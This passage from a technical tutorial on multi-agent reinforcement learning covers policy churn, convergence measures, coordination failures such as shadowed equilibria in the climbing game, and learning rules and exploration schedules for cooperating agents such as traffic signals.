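where γ is the discount factor and KL is averaged over the states the old policy visits. Let f be 1 when a queue blocks a junction and 0 otherwise, and take the joint KL of 0.001 from the ten-agent example. With γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, the share of blocked time can change by at most 0.40. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 4.4, although a share can't exceed 1.

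Xie and colleagues also measured such shifts in teams of language models that take turns adding to a shared text, fine-tuning the agents one after another. When later agents learned from data collected before the earlier updates, the shift in the situations the team encountered grew almost with the square of the team size (a fitted exponent of 1.91), so doubling the team would multiply the shift by 3.8. When the researchers collected new data after every update and limited each agent's KL divergence, the exponent was 1.05, and doubling the team would multiply the shift by 2.1.

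### Choosing what to measure about the service

A small total variation distance over whole trips guarantees that service changes little, but service can also change little when the distance is large. Suppose one robot always serves the left aisle of a warehouse and another the right, and learning makes them swap. The joint total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value, yet parcels arrive as quickly as before. Schaul and colleagues use the term "null space" for the set of policies that have the same value in every state. This set is large where several routes lead to the same result or where actions have no effect, such as pressing left while a game character is falling.

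A small average change in policy can also have a large effect on drivers. If a signal at the entrance to a bridge changes its greedy phase in only one state, and that state occurs on 1% of steps, the average total variation is 0.01. But if a queue is about to block the junction behind it in that state, the change may bring the whole district to a halt.

Outcome measures should therefore describe what users notice, such as travel time, the number of stops and the longest wait at a red light. The training reward is a poor substitute because it can stay the same when users' experience changes. When the two signals on the avenue switch from eastbound to westbound, they still score 10, but eastbound drivers who used to pass without stopping now have to wait. This change shows up in separate figures for each direction but not in the total. The robots' swap would also matter if a packer relied on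 the same robot coming to the same side.

Averages also hide rare bad cases. If one trip in a hundred takes ten minutes longer, the average rises by six seconds. An operator should report both the average and a high percentile, such as the travel time that 95% of trips stay under.

Any two simulated days differ by chance, so the operator should first compare runs of the old policy under different random seeds to find the normal spread. Running the old and new policies with the same vehicle arrivals removes much of that noise. Before anyone sees the results, the operator should decide how large a change would be unacceptable, since almost any difference can be explained away afterwards.

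### Building a fixed set of test situations

Live traffic changes from week to week, so testing on a fixed set of situations lets the operator separate a change in the policy from a change in the traffic. Each situation's record should include everything the agents observe, so that the operator can run the old and new joint policies on the same input. The operator can then calculate the distance between the two policies' action probabilities and simulate both for the length of a typical interaction to compare outcomes.

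Most of the set should be a random sample from the logs, so that common situations count the most. Rare but critical situations, such as a blocked bridge or a failed detector, should be in a separate list with its own results, because they would barely affect an average. No entry should appear in the training data. If behaviour changes in 10% of 500 randomly sampled situations, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points. If it changes in none of them, the true share could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence).

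Xie and colleagues replaced the smallest model in a three-model team, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one that had 8 billion. The team's score on a mathematics competition test immediately dropped by 18%, even though the replacement was larger. In another run, they first trained the new model on 500 contexts sampled from the existing team's work until its KL divergence on them was within the limit, which removed most of the drop. The experiment used language models, but the same check would suit a city that replaces the controller of one traffic signal.

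A fixed set of test situations slowly goes out of date, because a new joint policy leads to situations the old one never produced. The operator can add a new sample at each release and keep the original set, so that every release can still be compared with the first.

### Policy churn: greedy choices that keep changing

Policy churn is change in the greedy policy caused by a learning update, much of it unnecessary. Schaul and colleagues measured it in deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate action values with a neural network. DQN agents usually keep an older copy of the network to calculate learning targets. When the copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers compared the two networks on situations sampled from the agent's stored experience and counted how often the top-rated action differed.

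In a typical run on Atari video games, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states after a single gradient update. Across 15 games, the average was about 9% for DoubleDQN, a common variant of DQN, and 6% for R2D2, a much larger agent with a memory. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates a 10% change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

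Much of this change does not improve performance. Late in training, when the score had stopped rising, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at every update. In Pong, the agent was by then playing about as well as possible.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. Most of the changes were not swaps between equivalent actions, and churn stayed high when they fixed the training data or replaced the moving learning targets. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of the deep network. They conclude that churn probably needs both a network in which every update can affect all states and a noisy learning process. An agent with a separate table entry for each state and action, like the signals in the earlier examples, changes only the entry it updates, but a DQN signal that learns from a queue on the avenue may also change its choice for an empty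 street at midnight.

These experiments used a single agent, but the effect could be much larger in a group. If each of nine signals independently changed its greedy phase in 10% of states after every round of updates, at least one would change in 61% of states.

Churn also acts as exploration. On many of the games, DoubleDQN still learned well when the researchers set ε to zero after a short initial phase. When they also removed churn from its behaviour, by letting the older copy of the network choose the actions, performance often collapsed. Setting ε to zero therefore does not stop exploration while a deep network keeps learning, even though the exposure formula then gives zero.

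Letting a periodically refreshed copy of the network choose the actions also limits how often users see behaviour change. Schaul and colleagues found that a copy refreshed about every thousand updates kept most of the benefit for exploration. On that schedule, users see one policy change per thousand updates or so. Each change may be large, but the operator can run the fixed test set on the new copy before users see it.

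Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, try to reduce churn during training. They define it more narrowly, as change in the network's output for inputs outside the current training batch. Changes in value estimates alter the policy, which alters the next estimates, and the errors can build up over successive updates. At each update, their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored situations and adds a penalty, weighted by a coefficient, for changes in the network's output on them.

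CHAIN reduced churn and usually improved learning. In one test, Tang and Berseth used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to train simulated walking robots with networks four times the usual width. CHAIN raised the average final score from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. The gains were less consistent when agents learned from fixed datasets, and on one of six maze tasks the version of CHAIN that penalises policy changes scored slightly lower than the original algorithm (26.7 against 30.3).

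This is compatible with the finding that churn helps exploration, because CHAIN lowers churn without eliminating it, and the collapses that Schaul and colleagues observed came from removing churn and ε together. Neither study tested how much churn a group of agents needs, so an operator who adds a churn penalty should check that the agents still find improvements.

Churn also makes the limits on policy change reported during training less reliable. Tang and Berseth point out that PPO can keep its policy close to the old one on the current batch while violating the same limit on other states, including some it trained on earlier. The KL divergence or total variation is therefore worth recording on the fixed test set, which was not used in the update.

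### Measuring whether learning settles

Comparing two versions does not show where a long series of updates is heading. A policy that moves by 0.02 at every update may be approaching a stable point or going round in circles. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this from the recorded learning of the individual agents, where earlier theory mostly followed the average of a large population. They record the agents' parameters after each update, discard the early part of the run, and calculate four things:

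- **Spread.** The stationary distribution shows where the parameters spend their time in the long run. A single number, the Frobenius norm of their covariance matrix, summarises how widely they vary. It is low if the agents stay near one point.
- **Sensitivity.** The largest Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearly identical learning states move apart. A negative value means they converge, a value near zero suggests a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive one can be a sign of chaos.
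- **Recurrence.** A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Regular diagonal lines indicate a repeating pattern.
- **Shape.** The correlation dimension is about 0 for a fixed point and about 1 for a cycle. Higher fractional values suggest a more complicated path.

The experiments used independent deep Q-learners in four two-player games and in Simple Spread, a task in which three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding. The averages over eight runs were:

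| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |

Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, stands out on all three numbers. Its exponent of 0.039 means that a small difference between two learning states grows by about 4% per update and doubles in about 18 updates. The dimension is close to that of a cycle, and the recurrence plot has regularly spaced diagonals, as periodic motion does. Users of such a system would see its behaviour keep changing however long they waited.

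The evidence that the other games settle is weaker. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the Prisoner's Dilemma result as a stable fixed point, but by their own guide a cycle would also produce an exponent near zero, and 0.44 is not especially close to 0. For Simple Spread, they describe a noisy cycle within a generally stable region.

They also varied two settings in Matching Pennies. Raising the discount factor towards 1 suppressed the cycling. Lowering ε from 0.9 to zero led to a fixed point, while stopping at a small positive value produced cycles and stopping at larger values made the motion less structured. The final exploration rate therefore affects drift as well as exposure, but lowering it does not always reduce movement proportionally.

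The measures have practical limits, some of which Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The results depend on how long the run is and how much of its beginning the analyst discards, and the calculations become computationally demanding for large systems. The parameters are also not the same as behaviour. The researchers could express them as action probabilities under softmax but not under ε-greedy, where the spread therefore has a different scale and can change even when the actions don't. An operator can avoid this problem by recording the joint policy's action probabilities on the fixed test situations after each update and applying the same four measures to that record.

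## Keeping one agent's exploration from misleading the others

When an independent learner receives an unusually bad reward, it can't tell whether its partner explored, its partner changed policy for good, or the environment is noisy. Plain Q-learning lowers its estimate of the action it just took in all three cases. If the partner was only exploring, the action is as good as before and the new estimate is wrong. Other agents' exploration thus distorts an agent's value estimates and can make it abandon a good policy. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem.

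In the avenue game, where a mismatch scores 0, the distortion rarely does lasting harm. It becomes dangerous when the penalty for a mismatch is larger than the reward for a match.

### How exploration can undo a good policy

Claus and Boutilier used the climbing game to study such cases. Two agents choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

| | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c |
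|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For two neighbouring traffic signals, a could be a tightly timed green wave, b a looser one, and c a cautious timing that never performs very badly. If one signal uses a and the other uses b, a queue is left across the junction.

Suppose both agents have learned to play a. Each estimates a at 11 and c at about 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The policy can then unravel as follows:

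1. The second agent explores and draws b. Both agents receive −30.
2. The first agent lowers its estimate of a from 11 to 6.9, although it did nothing different. If the second agent draws b twice more in a row, the estimate falls to 3.2 and then to −0.1.
3. The first agent now rates c above a and switches to c.
4. The second agent still prefers a, but a now earns it 0 every time, so its estimate of a falls too. At some point it explores c, receives 5, and soon switches as well.
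5. Either agent that tries a alone now gets 0, which seems to confirm that a is a poor choice. To rediscover its value, both have to draw a at the same step.

Three exploratory actions have caused a lasting change in the joint policy. How likely this is depends on ε and α. At ε = 0.05, the second agent draws b about once every 60 steps, and by then the first agent's estimate has recovered almost completely. At ε = 0.5, it draws b about every six steps, when the estimate has recovered less than half of the last drop. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.1, a single penalty would lower the estimate from 11 to −9.5.

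Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call the result "optimal policy destruction". In one of their runs on a version of the game with random rewards, both agents rated action *a* highest after about 2,000 steps. They kept exploring, and by about step 2,500 they had switched to action *c*.

### Shadowed equilibria

A low learning rate smooths out occasional penalties, but it doesn't help if the average itself is misleading. Against a partner that picks its actions uniformly at random, the first agent's averages are:

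- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

The best joint choice requires action a, which has the lowest average. The second agent's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also prefers c.

A shadowed equilibrium is a good joint choice that looks bad to each agent while the others explore. Matignon and colleagues define it formally by comparing the worst rewards that can result when a single agent deviates. If one agent leaves the pair (a, a), the reward can drop to −30. If one agent leaves (c, c), it can't drop below 0. The pair (c, c) therefore shadows (a, a), and also (b, b), the game's other Nash equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium itself, because the first agent could raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. Other researchers call the learners' resulting preference for the safer choice relative overgeneralisation. Garrido-Merchán describes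 a similar general tendency for noisy independent learning to select the equilibrium that is safest against an unpredictable partner, even when another gives a higher reward.

How much exploration does it take to hide the best choice? If the partner's greedy action is a and it explores at rate ε, the first agent's values are

a: 11(1 − ε) − 6.33ε = 11 − 17.33ε

c: 0(1 − ε) + 1.67ε = 1.67ε

Action b is far behind, so a stays best while 11 > 19ε, or ε is below 11/19 (about 0.58). The game is not symmetric, and the same calculation for the second agent gives 11/21 (about 0.52). If both agents explore at the same rate, the pair is therefore stable only when that rate is below 0.52.

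These thresholds show when agents that already play (a, a) will stay there, but not whether agents will reach it from other actions. If the second agent's greedy action is c, the first agent values b at 6 − 11.67ε and c at 5 − 3.33ε, so it switches to b once ε falls below 0.12. The second agent also switches to b once ε falls below about 0.08. At (b, b), an agent that tries a alone gets −30, so both stay. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence, from (c, c) through (b, c) to (b, b), in softmax agents whose temperature fell over time. Lowering the exploration rate raised the reward from 5 to 7, but the agents did not reach the reward of 11 at (a, a).

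Their penalty game adds a second difficulty. Both agents receive 10 if they play a together or c together, 2 if they play b together, and a penalty k if one plays a and the other c. All other combinations give 0. With two equally good pairs, each agent can choose a sensible action and still end up with k. If the partner's greedy action is a, then a remains the best reply while

ε < 30/(22 − k)

For k = −100, the limit is about 0.25. If the penalty is milder than −8, action a remains the best reply at any exploration rate. Claus and Boutilier found that agents reached one of the best pairs less often as the penalty grew, even when they could see each other's actions.

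With more agents, the limit falls quickly. Suppose an action earns R if every partner does its part, costs P if any of them deviates, and competes with a safe action that always earns S. It is the better choice while the probability that at least one partner deviates is below

(R − S)/(R + P)

For R = 10, P = 100 and S = 2, that probability has to stay under 7.3%. If each agent has eight actions, ε can be at most about 0.083 with one partner, but only 0.011 with eight partners.

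### Five rules for handling bad results

Each of the following rules changes how an agent responds to a reward lower than it expected. The updates are written for a game with one state. In larger games, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) replaces r.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000, ignores disappointing rewards altogether:

Q(a) ← max[Q(a), r]

The estimate starts at the lowest possible reward and can only rise, so after a reward of −30, the estimate of a stays at 11. The rule assumes that the environment is deterministic and that every bad result comes from a mistake a partner will eventually stop making. Under these assumptions, Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the agents find an optimal joint policy.

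The rule also needs a tie-break, because in the penalty game actions a and c both end up with an estimate of 10. An agent therefore changes its greedy action only when another action's estimate exceeds the current one's, so both agents stay with the first good pair they find. When Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran the rule without the tie-break in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), the agents ended on a best pair in only 50.6% of 3,000 trials.

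Hysteretic Q-learning, the method they proposed in that paper, keeps the bad news but gives it less weight. It uses a learning rate α for increases and a smaller one, β, for decreases:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β[r − Q(a)] if r < Q(a)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a reward of −30 lowers the estimate of a from 11 to 10.6. The assumption is that the partners cause most bad results, but that the action itself causes some.

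The effect on a shadowed equilibrium can be calculated by assuming a uniformly random partner. Each action's estimate then settles around the point where increases and decreases balance. For action a, this means α(11 − Q) = β[Q + (Q + 30)], so Q = 6.7 when β is a tenth of α. The first agent's estimates for b and c settle at about 4.8 and 4.2, and the second agent's at about 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents now rank a first, as they do for any β below α/7.

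Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, forgives bad results early in training and takes them seriously later. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. A good result always counts. A bad result counts with probability

1 − exp(−1/(θT))

where θ sets the degree of leniency. At θ = 1, an agent initially takes account of 2% of bad results. After it has tried the action about 640 times, the figure is 39%, and after about 1,240 times almost every bad result counts. The rule assumes that early penalties come from partners who haven't learned yet, and that later ones are real. Its temperatures also control softmax exploration until their average drops below 2, when the agent becomes fully greedy. Wei and Luke found that this sudden stop prevented much of the policy destruction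 they had observed.

Recursive FMQ (short for "frequency maximum Q-value") judges how far to trust the best reward by how often it recurs. For each action, the agent stores the ordinary average estimate Q, the highest reward so far Qmax, and a frequency F. It ranks actions by

E = (1 − F)Q + F × Qmax

F resets to 1 when a new maximum appears. It then moves slowly towards 1 whenever the agent receives that maximum again and towards 0 whenever it receives less. If the agents coordinate on action a in the climbing game, F stays near 1 and E near 11. The rule assumes that agents can obtain a recurring reward by coordinating, while a rare one may be luck. It works only in single-state games.

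WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast policy hill-climbing", Bowling and Veloso, 2002) estimates action values as plain Q-learning does but changes the policy more slowly. At each step, the agent shifts a small amount of probability, δ, towards its top-rated action. The agent is winning when its current policy has a higher estimated value than its average past policy, and it uses a smaller δ when winning than when losing. Matignon and colleagues used 0.03 for winning and 0.06 for losing in their multi-state tests, so one misleading update could shift only a few percentage points of probability. The rule works the same way whatever caused a penalty. It protects the policy from brief disturbances, but because the estimates are still averages, a shadowed equilibrium misleads it as much as it misleads plain Q-learning.

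### The 2012 comparison

Matignon and colleagues tested plain Q-learning and four of these rules, tuning each rule's settings by trial and error. They left out lenient learning because they found its settings too hard to tune. Each figure below is the percentage of 500 trials that ended with the agents' greedy actions forming the best joint action. A trial lasted 1,000 to 5,000 repetitions with two agents and 80,000 with five.

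| Rule | Climbing | Climbing, (b, b) random | Penalty, k = −100 | Five agents | Five agents, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16 | not tested | 97 | 100 | 10 |
| Distributed | 100 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 82 | 100 | 91 | 56 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | not tested | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The five-agent game is an extended penalty game. If at least half the agents play a and the rest play c, all receive 10. If fewer than half play a and the rest play c, all receive −100. A safer combination, in which at least half play b and the rest play c, normally gives 2. In the random version it sometimes gives 12, which is more than the 10 from the best combination.

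On the deterministic climbing game, the three rules that discount penalties always succeeded, while plain Q-learning and WoLF-PHC usually failed. Plain Q-learning succeeded only 16% of the time with an unusually high learning rate of 0.9. The high rate was probably not what held it back, since it succeeded only 12% of the time with a rate of 0.1 in the 2007 tests by Matignon and colleagues. Plain Q-learning did much better in the penalty game, but only with a carefully chosen decaying schedule.

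### Why optimism fails when rewards are noisy

The second column of results comes from a climbing game in which (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so (a, a) with its steady 11 remains the best choice. But if both agents play b repeatedly, the rules value it very differently:

| Rule | Estimated value of b |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 7 |
| Recursive FMQ | 10.5 |
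| Hysteretic (β = α/10) | 12.7 |
| Distributed | 14 |

A distributed learner keeps the 14 and treats every 0 as a partner's mistake. It therefore prefers b to a, and further experience cannot correct this. Recursive FMQ takes into account that the 14 appears only half the time, and its estimate ends up just below 11.

A hysteretic learner values *b* below 11 only if β is more than 0.27 times α, and ranks *a* first against a random partner only if β is less than a seventh of α, so no fixed β meets both requirements. The rule still succeeded in 82% of trials, probably because many pairs had settled on *a* before they had played *b* together often enough to overrate it.

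Optimism also produces policies that do less to avoid real penalties. In another test by Matignon and colleagues, two predators on a grid earned 10 for catching a prey together and lost 50 for colliding or attacking without support. The prey moved at random, and the predators' moves sometimes failed. After training, distributed learners made about 25 captures per 1,000 greedy steps and received about six penalties, so they lost more than they earned. Hysteretic learners made about 40 captures with three penalties. WoLF-PHC did about as well, and plain Q-learning made the fewest captures and received the fewest penalties.

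### Later tests do not agree on a winner

In a harder version of the climbing game, every joint action has a random reward. For instance, (a, a) pays 10 or 12, while a combined with b pays 5 or −65. Wei and Luke tested it in 2016 with 10,000 runs per rule. Yehoshua and Amato (2020), in *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, ran it another 10,000 times. The success rates, in per cent, were:

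| Rule | 2012 survey | Wei and Luke's test | Yehoshua and Amato's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | not tested | 18 | 50 |
| Distributed | not tested | 39 | 38 |
| Hysteretic | 0 | 26 | 95 |
| Lenient | not tested | 90 | 35 |
| Recursive FMQ | 58 | not tested | not tested |
| Hybrid | not tested | not tested | 99 |

Results for hysteretic learning on the same game range from complete failure to near-perfect success. Lenient learning does far better in the paper that proposed this version than in the later paper. Yehoshua and Amato's own method, hybrid learning, likewise does best in their test. Hybrid learning uses the highest reward seen for each action during the first tenth of training and the average reward after that.

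Differences in settings probably explain much of this. Yehoshua and Amato used an exploration rate of only 0.01 for their own method and noted that higher rates made it unstable. Their table of default settings also lists the lenient learner's minimum temperature as 50 and its maximum as 2. Wei and Luke's values are the reverse, so this may be a misprint. Even on the deterministic climbing game, plain Q-learning reached 59% in Yehoshua and Amato's test, compared with 17% in Wei and Luke's. Published success rates are therefore useful for choosing which rules to test, but the rules need to be compared again on the actual system, with equal effort spent on tuning each one.

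Starting values also need to be chosen carefully. If an optimistic learner's initial estimate is higher than any reward it can receive, it will never see a result good enough to correct that estimate. Wei and Luke's lenient learner did well on the climbing game with low starting values, but its success rate fell quickly once those values exceeded about 10.

### Successors that use deep networks

In games too large for tables, agents learn from stored experience, so one misleading episode can affect many later updates. In 2018, Palmer and colleagues proposed keeping such episodes out of the memory. Their method, NUI-DDQN, allows an estimate to decrease only when the reward lies within a range called a "negative update interval". They tested it on their firefighter game, in which agents irrevocably choose whether to take an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket to the fire.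 These options correspond to a, b and c in the climbing game.

For each type of equipment, the agent records the highest total reward it has received and a lower limit, which starts at the same value. The agent stores an episode in the memory only if its reward is at least the lower limit and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment. The lower limit falls gradually, but only after episodes whose reward comes close to the highest one, so a long period of mismatches can't reduce it.

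Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times for at least 5,000 episodes. With deterministic rewards, lenient learners and sufficiently optimistic hysteretic learners could find the best pair. With noisy rewards, optimism led some hysteretic learners to choose other equipment. Lenient learners had not settled even after 10,000 episodes if their temperatures fell slowly, but a period of mismatches could mislead them if the temperatures fell quickly. NUI-DDQN mostly settled on the explosive device, although a few runs failed when all rewards were random and the agents chose their equipment out of each other's sight.

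The method has two requirements that many systems may not meet. Even an unlucky coordinated result has to be better than the penalty for a mismatch, or the agent can't tell the two apart. The designer also has to specify which choice defines an episode, such as the choice of equipment in this game.

Changing the environment sometimes helps as much as a new learning rule. When the firefighters could see each other at the equipment store, most methods earned higher rewards, because one agent could wait for the other's choice and match it. Two traffic signals could coordinate the same way if one transmitted its next phase before the other had to decide.

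The optimistic ε-greedy method of Zhang and colleagues (2025) uses an additional network to track the highest return each action might achieve, and never revises that estimate downwards. This network steers exploration towards promising actions, while the ordinary value estimates still decide the greedy action and learn from bad results. The method can work only if the agent's partners have some chance of playing the matching actions.

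Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the degree of optimism adjustable. In place of the average reward, a single-state version of their method would use

(1/κ) ln E[exp(κr)]

where E is the average over what the partners do and κ is the optimism setting. Near κ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and for very large κ it approaches the highest reward. In the climbing game with a random partner, κ = 0.2 gives the first agent values of 6.0, 4.5 and 2.3 for a, b and c, so a is no longer shadowed. The second agent also ranks a first. If (b, b) pays 14 or 0, its value at this setting is 10.8, just below the 11 for (a, a). At κ = 0.25 it would be 11.3, and the agents would prefer the wrong pair. The formula can therefore pass both tests that a fixed β could not, but only within a narrow range of settings.

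The advantage in their experiments was smaller. On a task in which two agents balance a ball on a table, the best setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. The 1.3-point lead over hysteretic Q-learning is smaller than either method's standard deviation. The clearer benefit was consistency, with a standard deviation of 1.6 against 4.1 for plain Q-learning. Their version for independent agents also relies on an equation that holds only if each joint action always leads to the same next state.

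*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) addresses a different source of error, which is that a small batch of experience can by chance contain too many of a partner's exploratory actions, even when the exploration rate is low. Its method, CoSER, uses a central sampler during training to bring the mix of joint actions in the data closer to what the agents' policies imply. *QSIM* (2026) addresses overestimation, the main danger of optimism, by weighting value estimates by how similar the actions are. Both papers include among their tests a climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced nearly three decades earlier.

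### Choosing a learning rule

Three checks in a simulator narrow down the choice. The first is whether the agents share a reward. If each traffic signal's reward depends only on its own queue, a neighbour may keep causing penalties because it benefits from doing so, and an agent that gives those penalties less weight will learn the wrong values.

The second is whether exploration hides the best joint action. The operator can fix the partners' greedy policies at the best known joint policy, let them explore at the planned rate, and compare each agent's average return from its part of that policy with its return from a safer alternative. The third is whether the environment is noisy. The operator can switch off learning, set every ε to zero, and repeat the same joint action from the same state. Any remaining variation in the reward or the next state comes from the environment.

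| Result of the checks | Rule to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | WoLF-PHC | It may settle on a safe but poor joint policy |
| Shared reward, best action not hidden | Plain Q-learning with low ε and α | Its policy may keep changing as partners explore |
| Best action hidden, no noise | Distributed Q-learning with the tie-break | Starting values that are too high never come down |
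| Best action hidden, noise, one state | Recursive FMQ | It becomes less reliable if every outcome is noisy |
| Best action hidden, noise, many states | Hysteretic or lenient learning | Results depend heavily on β or on how fast leniency fades |
| One choice decides a long episode | Negative update intervals | Unlucky results may look like mismatches |

This largely follows the advice of Matignon and colleagues, who recommend distributed Q-learning for deterministic games and WoLF-PHC or recursive FMQ for noisy ones. They also concluded that no rule they tested could handle every difficulty at once. If the agents can observe each other's actions, another option is to rate each action by its best possible result, weighted by how likely the partner is to cooperate. In a preliminary test by Claus and Boutilier, agents using this method reached a best pair of actions every time in a penalty game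 with k = −10.

Traffic arrivals are random and a signal network has many states, so signals that share a reward and are penalised for mismatched actions belong in the fifth row. Hysteretic learning is the easier of the two to start with, because it adds only one setting to plain Q-learning. The operator can try several values of β, from a tenth of α upwards, and keep the one with the best greedy performance across repeated training runs.

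A better learning rule protects the agents' estimates from each other's exploration, but users still experience the mismatched actions. Two agents that have learned (a, a) and keep exploring at ε = 0.05 receive −30 on about 3.2% of steps, whichever rule they use. This lowers their average reward from 11 to 9.3. Only reducing or coordinating their exploration can close the gap.

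## Setting each agent's exploration rate over time

When agents stop exploring, they no longer disrupt each other with random actions, but if they stop too early, they settle on whichever actions they rated highest at the time. An operator can hold the exploration rate constant, lower it on a schedule, or adjust it based on how well the team is coordinating.

### How much exploration a schedule provides

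The table compares four schedules over the first million steps. The linear one is common in StarCraft experiments. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses the exponential one, ε = e^(−βt), for competing price-setting programs.

| Schedule | ε at step 100,000 | ε at step 1,000,000 | Random draws by then | Random draws afterwards |
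|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50,000 | No limit |
| Linear from 1 to 0.05, then constant | 0.905 | 0.05 | 525,000 | No limit |
| Exponential, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.67 | 0.018 | 245,000 | About 4,600 in total |
| 1/t | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 14 | No limit, but about 2 in the next nine million steps |

A decaying schedule is called GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") if exploration shrinks towards zero while the agent still tries every action infinitely often. Convergence proofs for a single Q-learner often rely on this condition. Of the four schedules, only 1/t meets it, and only in a game with one state. Even there, 1/t explores far too little to be useful. The exponential schedule explores a great deal and then effectively stops. Most schedules that people call GLIE in practice behave like the exponential one, so the proofs don't cover them even for one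 agent.

### A constant rate

With a constant rate, global exploration stays at the level the operator set, and agents test neglected actions for as long as the system runs. But they also keep making mistakes, and each agent's exploration can continue to undo what the others have learned.

The damage this does depends mainly on the learning rule. Matignon and colleagues gave two agents a constant ε of 0.05 in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a better one on which both agents must then pick matching actions. When a mismatch carried no penalty, plain Q-learning found the better route in all 200 trials. When the penalty was 100, it did so in only 6% of trials, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning still succeeded every time. An operator who wants a constant rate should therefore choose a rule that tolerates the partners' exploration.

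### A decaying rate and the 2012 schedule test

Plain Q-learning can do much better if exploration fades at the right speed. Matignon and colleagues tested this on the two-agent penalty game, where matching on a or c pays 10, matching on b pays 2, and mixing a with c costs 100. The agents chose by softmax, with a temperature of

T = T₀ × δᵗ

after t rounds. Each setting ran for 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds, and a trial succeeded if the final greedy actions formed one of the two best pairs. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

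| T₀ | δ | Success | Round when T falls below 1 | Rounds between T = 100 and T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0% | 81 | 44 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 61.7% | 848 | 458 |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 84.0% | 1,700 | 919 |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 96.6% | 2,835 | 1,533 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 73.4% | Not reached | 1,046, ending at T = 12 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 85.3% | 1,240 | 919 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 84.8% | 919 | 919 |

Fast decay fails because the agents settle on an action while their partners are still acting at random. Against a random partner, a and c each average −30 and b averages 0.67, so b looks best. At δ = 0.9, the temperature is below 1 by round 81, and both agents keep playing b for 2 points a round. If either agent tries a while the other plays b, it gets 0, so it has no reason to switch.

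The useful exploration probably happens between T = 100 and T = 1. In that range, a penalty of 100 discourages an action, but a difference of a few points doesn't determine the choice, so the agents can match on a or c by chance and begin to repeat it. Among the runs that cooled fully, success rises with the number of rounds spent in this range. The three runs at δ = 0.995 each spent 919 rounds there and succeeded about equally often, although one of them started at a temperature 50 times higher than another.

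The slowest schedule, δ = 0.998, fails instead because the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends. At that temperature, an agent that values a at 10, b at 0 and c far lower would still play b about 30% of the time. The learning rate of 0.9 that Matignon and colleagues used for this game makes this worse, because a single round in which the partner plays b cuts the estimate for a from 10 to 1. The final greedy action can then depend on the last few rounds. The temperature would have fallen below 1 after about 1,250 more rounds, so this schedule might well have succeeded with a later deadline.

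An operator can avoid both failures by choosing the length of training first and then calculating the decay:

δ = (final temperature / T₀)^(1/rounds)

Lowering the temperature from 5,000 to 1 over 3,000 rounds requires δ = 0.9972, almost exactly the best setting in the test. The final temperature has to be small compared with the differences in value that matter, and the operator may not know those differences in advance.

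Larger teams need longer schedules. In an extended penalty game, Matignon and colleagues lowered the temperature nine times more slowly for five agents than for two, and ran trials eight times as long. They warn that finding a good schedule takes knowledge of the task and becomes too complicated as the number of agents grows. They add that a smaller learning rate is a safer way to reduce the noise, but it slows learning even further.

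### Why a changing world needs a floor

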